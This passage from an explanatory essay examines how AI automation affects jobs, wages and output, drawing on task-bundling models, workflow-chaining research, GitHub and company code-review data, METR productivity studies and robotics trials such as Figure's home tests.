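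Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure scores overstate how many people will lose their jobs. The scores could understate losses in jobs with very few tasks. Imas's post gives the example of long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if that was the only human task left, but it still has to employ the worker if nineteen others remain. So a trucking company has a strong reason to automate driving, while a management consultant with eight exposed tasks may become better at the job rather than lose it.

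### Why automation can come in bundles

If machines were free, the terminal company would automate the technician's tasks one at a time as θ rose past each threshold, but it may not do so if it has to rent them. Suppose the machines have reached quality 2, the technician's original quality, and each costs 23 units of output to rent.

| Machines rented | Output | Rent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
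| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 37.9 | 23 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 64 | 46 | 18 |
| 3 | 64 | 69 | −5 |

Renting two machines makes money even though renting only one loses money, because each machine multiplies what the other contributes. A manager who tried a single machine as a pilot would reject the technology. If the machines were improving slowly, the firm would go straight from none to two when θ passed about 1.97. This is Gans and Goldfarb's second result, that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly. In this example, the result holds only if qualities multiply and each machine has a cost.

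*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones, as reading fault reports helps the technician with repairs. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because people no longer need the practice.

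### Wages under partial automation

The third result is that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job. In the illustration, the most a firm would pay to keep the technician is the output of the technician with the best number of machines, minus the output of four machines alone. The table again excludes rent.

| Machine quality θ | Output with the technician | Output of four machines | Most the firm would pay |
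|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The technician's value to the firm rises 27-fold and then falls to zero, even though the machines improve steadily. As a share of output, that value falls the whole time, from 100% to 25% at quality 6 and then to zero. A reader's comment under Imas's post warns white-collar workers that they will become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose their value. Gans is more cautious, writing that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm also has a better alternative.

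The enormous outputs come from letting quality rise without limit. In Kremer's version, where no task can preserve more than 100% of a product's value, the gains would be much smaller. The last column shows the most the technician could earn, but the wage might be far lower if thousands of other people could do the remaining task equally well, because they would compete for the work.

Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2026) that automation's effect on a job depends on whether it raises or lowers the expertise that the remaining tasks require. Gans illustrates this with an accounting clerk. If software does the routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with exceptions and difficult clients, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If software instead removes the most demanding part of a job, more people can do it, and wages may fall while employment grows. *AI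 Exposure Scores* (2026) describes some evidence for this distinction. Klein Teeselink and Carey examined hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that only automation that lowered the required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses, though 39 countries are few for a statistical comparison.

Pay per worker can also rise while the number of workers falls. In an example from Imas's post, ten people each make one calculator a day until automation lets each make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker and dismisses nine. If lower prices increase sales more than tenfold, it hires more workers. The focus mechanism makes each worker more productive, but the number of workers the firm needs also depends on how much customers buy.

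### Unbroken runs of steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the order of the technician's tasks makes no difference. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that order matters a great deal, because a person has to check what AI produces and one check can cover several consecutive steps.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the three middle steps as a single run, which they call an AI chain. The data scientist then reads only the finished report and never looks at the intermediate results. If a chain fails, AI tries again, so the expected human time is

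time for one check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the probability that AI succeeds at one step. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't require another check.

This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues take three consecutive steps, with times that could be minutes:

| Step | Time for a person | Time for one check | AI's chance of success |
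|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered alone, the second step should go to the person, who needs 6 minutes to do it. AI would need more than three attempts on average, and checking them would take almost 12 minutes. If the firm assigns each step separately, the person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three as a chain and the person checks only the last, the expected total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The person no longer has to do the long first step, and AI does the second because giving it to the person would break the chain.

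That chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the result relies on the person recognising every failure from the final output. The architecture job in the Remote Labor Index, in which an attractive picture hid a crude 3D model, suggests this is optimistic. Demirer and colleagues also assume that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one, but they argue that chaining would still save time if each extra step added some checking, as long as this took less time than the step would take on its own.

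Two jobs can have the same share of steps that suit AI and still gain different amounts from it. In another of the paper's examples, both jobs have two steps that suit AI and two that don't. A suitable step takes a person 8 minutes, checking an AI attempt at it takes 6 minutes, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. An unsuitable step takes a person 6 minutes, checking an AI attempt takes 3.5 minutes, and AI succeeds 30% of the time.

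| Order of the steps | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, unsuitable, suitable, unsuitable | A person does everything | 28 minutes |
| Suitable, suitable, unsuitable, unsuitable | AI does the first two, with one check | 24.2 minutes |

A single suitable step isn't worth giving to AI, because the expected checking time is 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes, and the person could do the step in 8. Two steps together need 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, of checking and replace 16 minutes of work. The scattered job therefore uses no AI, even though the two jobs would get the same exposure score. A hospital technician's job is scattered if they have to keep alternating between a screen and an infusion pump, and clustered if they can do all the screen work first.

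Better AI can also change such jobs abruptly. In a two-step example on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses AI for the easier step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. The benefit of further improvement jumps at each threshold. Gans and Goldfarb attribute sudden changes to how workers reallocate their time, while Demirer and colleagues attribute them to the position of the steps. Both explanations could apply to the same job.

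### Evidence from recorded AI use

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it was already doing, and in what order people did them. They took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O*NET, the American government's database of jobs, and used Eloundou and her co-authors' exposure ratings to judge which ones AI could do. To see where people were using AI, they used conversations with the chatbot Claude that Anthropic, its maker, had matched to O*NET tasks. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini to supply it. They also used a catalogue of 13,482 steps that practitioners had put in order, covering 525 groups of business processes such as procurement and order management.

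The first prediction was that AI steps would come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business catalogue. Both averages were higher than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same steps, but most AI use still consisted of single steps.

The second prediction was that AI would be more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. In O*NET, having AI do an adjacent step raised the probability by 11 percentage points. This fell to between 4 and 6 points when Demirer and colleagues compared similar occupations, or similar tasks in different occupations. In those comparisons, steps two places away had practically no effect. If some occupations simply used AI for everything, the more distant steps should have shown an effect too. The order of the steps still came from a language model, although the results held up when the researchers varied the prompt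 in ten ways.

The third prediction, that scattering the steps suited to AI reduces its use, has mixed support. In the business catalogue, when scattering was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is well recorded. That is plausible, but the catalogue also has a weakness, since its AI labels come from matching each step to the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of its steps count as done by AI.

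Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests shows that chaining caused the pattern. Chatbot conversations are also an imperfect record of how firms organise work. The usage data come from a 2025 study, done before agents could work unsupervised for many hours, so chains are probably longer now.

### Redrawing the job

The technician's rising value depends on the terminal company keeping the job's tasks together. The company could instead have one specialist do the repairs that four technicians used to do and dismiss the other three. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) studies how firms decide which tasks to combine into one job. In its model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so giving routine tasks to an expert wastes expensive time. But if somebody else does them, that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Firms draw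 the boundaries between jobs where these costs balance.

Demirer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. In their model, a worker's cost is the total skill the job requires multiplied by the total time it takes, including time spent handing work to the next person. A university pays a professor's rate for wiping the board because finding a cheaper person in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. When work returns from AI to a human, someone always has to check it or do manual work, and if the next step belongs to a different person, someone also has to hand the work over.

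AI affects both sides of this trade-off. It reduces the skill and time that some tasks need, which favours broad jobs. It can also summarise finished work for the next person, which makes handovers easier and favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger. According to Gans, automation tends to split a job when the machine has standard interfaces, so that anybody can pass work to it and take work back. It can widen a job when running the machine requires knowledge that the worker already has. If the parts-ordering system needs only a fault code, a clerk can use it, but if it needs someone who has seen the broken terminal, the technician will probably run it.

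Gans's essay describes a hospital where a radiologist reads scans and advises physicians, while a technical specialist handles quality control and the AI models. Once AI reads the scans, the hospital could combine advising physicians and overseeing the models in one broad job, or keep them separate. The radiologist's pay might then depend largely on a skill that hardly affected it before, and skill at reading scans might no longer add to it. An estimate of AI's effect on wages that assumes the old job still exists would leave out this change.

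Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs whose tasks a firm can easily separate (weak bundles) from those whose tasks it can't (strong bundles). In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job becomes narrower. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the work but doesn't replace the person. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years but still needed human agents to notice what customers weren't saying and to avoid the kind of conversation that ends up on social media. A senior manager said that separating this work from the routine part would require constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high."

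That cost could fall without AI learning to handle the delicate conversations. In Gans's model, AI that preserves context as work passes between people can change how tasks are grouped into jobs without automating any of them. If the Hangzhou firm's system could brief an agent well enough for the agent to take over mid-call, the firm might leave the routine work to AI and employ fewer people, who would spend the whole day on difficult customers.

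## What happened in software when code became cheap

Software is a good place to test these models because AI has greatly reduced the work of writing code, and the websites that host code keep dated records of the steps that follow.

A developer writes lines of code in files, then saves a group of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. After one or more commits, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes. A reviewer reads them, may ask for corrections, and eventually merges them into the main version of the project. Each project has a repository, which stores the files and their history. From time to time, the developers package the files as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

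### Much more code, slightly more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, who adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed a few months later, work on a task alone and submit a pull request.

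Developers often try a new tool just as they start a busy spell, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier who had opened a pull request around the corresponding date. Using developers from a year earlier excludes people from the comparison group who were already using AI without leaving a public trace. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed, and express output as a percentage of each developer's earlier average.

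| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable | 1.3 |

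With all three generations of AI coding tools, commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Interactive agents alone increase lines of code more than eightfold, but releases by only 20%.

The gains don't seem to come from developers taking up agents during busy spells. When Demirer, Musolff and Yang ran the same comparison for Docker, a software packaging tool that doesn't use AI, commits settled 23% higher, compared with 109% higher for interactive agents. Wordy AI code could explain some of the rise in lines of code, but it wouldn't add commits or pull requests.

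The 30% increase in releases is the sum of a 10% gain among developers who took up autocomplete in 2022 and a 20% gain among those who took up interactive agents in 2025, so no single group raised its releases by 30%. Autonomous agents add nothing to the total because they can't publish releases. The 20% is an average of very different results. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were about 1% and 0%. Claude Code's users may have gained more because it is a better tool or because they were better programmers.

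A percentage gain also can't be calculated from zero, so the release figures exclude everyone who had released nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters remained. The figures may therefore understate how much more software came out, because they omit anyone who used an agent to finish and publish a first program. Releases were also still increasing gradually during the thirty weeks after adoption, and some of the new code probably shipped after that period.

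Other features of the study could have the opposite effect. Its averages weight occasional contributors and full-time professionals equally, and the occasional contributors gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The data also cover only public repositories. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 suggest that the study's method finds about a quarter of the people using autonomous agents, though it captures 73% of what those people do with them.

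### How the pattern gives a σ of 0.25

The value of σ that the earlier sections borrowed comes from the autocomplete column. Autocomplete helps with nothing except writing lines, so any gain at a later step must have come through the steps before it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang assume that each step combines the output of the previous step with a fixed amount of human effort. If G is how many times larger the previous step's output becomes, the output of the next step grows by a factor of

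(θ × G^(−r) + 1 − θ)^(−1/r)

where r is again (1 − σ)/σ. The weight θ measures how much a step depends on the one before it: a small increase of 1% in the previous step's output raises this step's output by θ%. They start from the measured 228% rise in lines, apply the formula five times, and look for the θ and σ that bring the predictions closest to the measured gains. The best fit is a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25, which makes r equal to 3.

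| Step | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +19% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

A lower θ makes the gain shrink faster overall, while a low σ makes most of it disappear at the first step and the rest fade slowly. The measured gains follow the second pattern, so the fitted σ is low.

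With these values, even an infinite amount of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, barely more than the 9% gain from autocomplete. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so in the model they must have helped with later steps as well as with writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reach the same conclusion from the middle of the table, where the formula predicts only about a third of interactive agents' gains in files, commits and pull requests.

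This is a rough way to measure σ, because it fits two numbers to five results from a 2022 tool and assumes that σ and θ are the same at every step. The paper describes the model as highly stylised and the result as suggestive.

The table is also weaker evidence about code review than it first appears. Most of the gain disappears between the counts of lines and files, while the developer is still working alone. The table counts pull requests when developers open them, so the fall from 228% to 11% happens before any reviewer reads the code. A long review queue might discourage developers from opening more, but a simpler explanation is that deciding what to build and fitting the pieces together still took their own time. Review can directly explain only the losses after that point. With interactive agents, the gain then falls substantially, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, though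 testing, planning and release timing also come between the two.

### More apps, but no more use

If developers are producing more software, some of it should reach the public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, although that growth began before agents arrived. New apps on Google Play had long been declining and fell to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered modestly to about 60,000. Growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

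Apple's increase is much larger than the 30% rise in releases on GitHub. One likely reason is that the stores' figures include newcomers, whom the GitHub release figures exclude.

But people did not use more new software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Chrome's kept falling. The share of apps with almost no audience rose. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

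The data can't distinguish between two explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to write an app but people still have to test it, polish it and find out what customers want. Or the apps may be just as good, but users have limited attention and the stores' search rankings can show only so many apps. Better AI might relieve the bottleneck if it lies in making software, as in the first explanation, rather than with customers, as in the second.

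Demirer, Musolff and Yang go further and argue that the new apps can't have helped users much even by suiting their tastes better, since so few found an audience. That seems too strong, because the number of apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If 21% of 40,000 new apps reach ten ratings, that makes 8,400 apps, while 14% of 100,000 makes 14,000. These figures come from slightly different months, but they suggest that more apps than before found a small audience while total use stayed flat, so some users may have found an app that suited them better. Three months is also a short time for an app to become known, and the stores do not cover software that companies write for themselves.

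### A company that doubled its pull requests

The GitHub data follow individuals, many of whom work on their own projects. A company can reorganise its whole process around AI, as one mid-sized business software company did after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

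The company reached the target only in the tenth month. Its active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use and had roughly doubled after nine months. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

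The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers were not meeting this target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, which is a risk when a measure becomes a target. The number of new features per developer also roughly doubled. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, since developers were active only about one more day a month.

It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. The company was also changing in other ways over the same months. When He et al. compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, the gain at April 2026 levels of use was 46%. Their estimates of the average gain from adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and one of the stricter methods gives a result that could be due to chance.

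The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools and had many new repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Most large companies depend on old code, so He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound.

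### How the company got past review

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company dealt with this mainly by changing who did the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
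| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The paper counts these as light reviews, though some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests on which a person commented rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. On average, each reviewer was giving about as many detailed reviews as before. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity, and the company handled the extra work without human review.

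Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received a detailed human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more of them skipped detailed human review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the small rise in releases to human steps that hold output back. This company, by contrast, removed much of a human step and doubled its count. The findings are compatible because the company had set the review requirement itself and could relax it. In effect, it raised σ by accepting automated reviews in place of many human ones. A firm has less freedom when the approval must come from an outsider, such as the terminal company's partner bank.

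The two studies also measure output at different stages. He et al. had no release records, so they can't tell whether customers received twice as many improvements. On GitHub, pull requests rose 2.5-fold with all three generations of tools, while releases rose by 30%. The company's bottleneck may likewise have moved from review to a later step, such as deciding which features to offer.

### What flat reverts can show about quality

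If a company reviews less of its code and nothing goes wrong, perhaps it never needed so much review. The main evidence is the rate of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something. As human review declined, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly.

He and his colleagues also checked whether AI-written code soon needed fixing. In the week after an AI-written pull request was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes reflect a busy week more than bad code.

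This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If the automated reviewers had let through a lot of code that plainly didn't work, engineers would have had to undo it within days. Some of the human reviews the company gave up may have added little, since half of all pull requests were approved without a comment before the order.

Reverts are a much poorer guide to slower or less visible damage. A flat revert rate can also conceal a growing number of failures, and the number is what matters to customers. At a 2% rate, an increase from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 raises reverts from 20 to 62. Engineers may also have become less likely to undo a faulty change, because AI can write a correction in minutes. In the same estimates, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes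 dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced.

A count of reverts includes only faults that somebody has noticed. A security hole might stay hidden for years, and code that works today may be hard to change later. Reviewing also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, and reverts don't measure how much of that knowledge a team has lost. Research on these slower effects is divided. He and colleagues cite several studies that link AI tools to more complicated code and weaker understanding among developers, but also a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Records of outages and security incidents over several years would be better evidence than reverts, but the study had no such records and didn't cover a long enough period.

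### From time saved to value

Counts of commits, pull requests and releases don't measure how useful the work is. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has tried several other measures. Its best-known result is now dated. In an experiment using tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, in which 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Ten developers from the original experiment now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both results are consistent with no gain. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. By early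 2026, it had become difficult to find developers willing to work without AI.

People can finish tasks faster without a proportional increase in the value of their work. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people take on less important tasks when those tasks take less time. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needs it.

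Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

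METR (2026) also estimated how much time seven of its technical staff saved on tasks they gave to Claude Code in January 2026. The savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain because the staff chose which tasks to give to AI. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa made an argument equivalent to Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of someone's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, reducing coding time to zero can at most double their output of code. The eightfold rise in lines on GitHub is far above that limit, so much of the added code must have needed less human work per line than before or have been less valuable.

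AI research provides a more recent test, in which the output is a better model. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that there was no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

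That effect is larger than the 20% or 30% gain in releases on GitHub, and comes from tools about a year newer. It is also hard to check. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A model can also improve its score on a well-defined task without the agreement of a customer, a regulator or a partner bank.

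## Why physical work is automated later than screen work

Developers can write, test and release a program without leaving their desks, but someone has to be there in person to fit an infusion pump. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work a person could do remotely with a computer accounts for only a third of American GDP. The gains from AI will stay limited until machines can do the physical tasks that the rest requires. How long that takes depends partly on what makes a task physical.

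### Hands, places and waiting times

Some physical work needs skilled hands. Some needs a person to be in a particular place, even if they do little there. Some includes a process, such as concrete setting or a patient recovering, that takes the same time whoever is in charge. Most jobs mix these in different proportions.

| Job | Skilled hands | Being there | Fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
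| Electrician rewiring an old house | Threading cable through walls, joining wires | The work is inside the house, and every house is different | Very little |
| Carer looking after a dementia patient at night | Now and then, to help the patient back to bed | Most of the job | None, though the shift lasts all night |
| Clinical trial of a new drug | Taking blood, running scans | Patients and nurses have to meet | Months or years of watching patients |

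Rewiring is hard to automate mainly because it requires dexterous hands. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review of robots by Rivière and Denain for Epoch AI, found that no robot had yet attempted to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, a much tidier space than the wall of an old house. An AI system might tell a less experienced person which wire to move, but that person would still have to move it by hand.

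A night carer in a care home spends most of the shift waiting. Sensors and an AI system could watch twenty bedrooms at once, so the home might need fewer staff awake. But when a patient tries to climb out of bed, someone has to be there within a minute or so, which limits how many rooms one carer can cover. A robot controlled by an operator in another city could remove the need for a person at the bedside, but it would still take up the operator's time.

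Enough capable robots would end shortages of hands and of people on site, because these are limits on capacity. Extra robots don't reduce latency, such as a fixed waiting time. In the clinical trial, robots could take every blood sample without shortening the months of observation, just as extra technicians would not shorten the terminal company's shop trial.

### How much of a clinical trial is waiting

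BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from its first test in people to approval. Small safety trials took 2.3 years, early trials of whether the drug worked 3.6, large comparative trials 3.3, and the regulator's review 1.3.

So far, AI has saved time mainly before clinical trials begin. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, reports that between 2021 and 2024 its projects typically took 12 to 18 months to produce a molecule ready for formal safety testing, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by conventional methods. If design takes three years and trials and approval take 10.5, halving the design time shortens the whole process from 13.5 years to 12. Even instant design would shorten it only to 10.5 years, making the process about 1.29 times as fast.

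Some of those 10.5 years could be avoided. Insilico's trial of its drug for a lung-scarring disease gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks, but the trial started in 2023 and the company didn't announce results until late 2024. Most of that time must have gone on signing up hospitals, finding patients and checking data, and AI could speed up much of this.

Enrolling more people can also shorten the wait for a trial's results. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in late July 2020, enrolled about 44,000 volunteers and had a result by 9 November. This kind of trial ends once enough volunteers have fallen ill, so a bigger trial finishes sooner. But if a side effect takes two years to appear, adding volunteers won't reveal it any earlier.

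AI might help patients more by making trials succeed more often. According to BIO, about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials won approval. If better design doubled that share, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though each trial would take as long as before.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well without noticing how complicated these tasks are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult even when it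 takes few steps.

Some kinds of movement no longer fit the paradox. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports that in August 2026 humanoid robots beat human records in the 100 metres, the 1,500 metres and the high jump. Yet separating two pieces of fabric is still a demanding test for them, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The robot has to grip the cloth firmly enough to pick it up without pulling it out of shape.

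Rivière and Denain explain why robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but one that reaches ten centimetres to the side of a glass will miss it. Handling objects also involves forces that are hard to simulate, so training in a simulator helps less with handling than with moving around. No one could have predicted from Moravec's paradox alone that robots would be able to sprint before they could sort laundry.

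### Little recorded data on touch and movement

Developers trained language models on text that people had been putting online for decades. No comparable archive exists of how people move their hands, and there is even less data on how hard they press. The most direct way to collect this data is for a person to steer a robot through a task, but each hour of data requires at least an hour of somebody's work and the use of a robot.

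Researchers have started recording people instead. *RDT2* collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device to train a model that can control several kinds of robot. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video, over twenty times as much as earlier efforts. Each tenfold increase in video reduced the model's prediction errors by about the same amount, and models with fewer errors did better on real robots. Progress is therefore predictable but increasingly expensive, because each further improvement of the same size requires ten times as much video as the last.

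Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, is collecting far more data. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's dataset, Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, Index takes about ten hours to add as much as the EgoScale collection contains.

The lack of data may therefore be the first cause of delay to disappear, at least for movement. Touch will probably take longer, because video shows where a hand goes but not how tightly it grips. The fingertips of Figure's current robot, Figure 03, can detect a force of three grams, but touch data has to come from robots at work, unless the people in the recordings wear sensors too.

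### Unfamiliar places

A robot that does a task well in one building may fail at it in the next. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, argued in *π0.5* (2025) that this was the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. At the time, robots running its models could already fold laundry.

How well a robot folds depends heavily on its surroundings. Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. It stood in one place and folded almost identical items. Similar work in strangers' homes is much harder, as Figure found when it tested its model Helix 2.5.

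Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Figure 03 robot. The robot did three chores in them without training in those homes or with the toys, towels and bedclothes used there. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole chore, and as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For comparison, Figure ran the same trials with a version of the model that had never learned from Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the results.

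| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's announcement gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420 trials, which is 8%.)

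极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some competitors said the system doesn't really generalise. Their criticism is fair if generalising means taking on any chore, because Figure had trained the robot on the same three chores in other places, with a separate version of the model for each chore. Figure also ran and scored the test itself, in one part of one country. But the two versions in each comparison had the same design and the same training on the chore, so it is hard to explain a rise from 8% to 56% by anything other than the human recordings.

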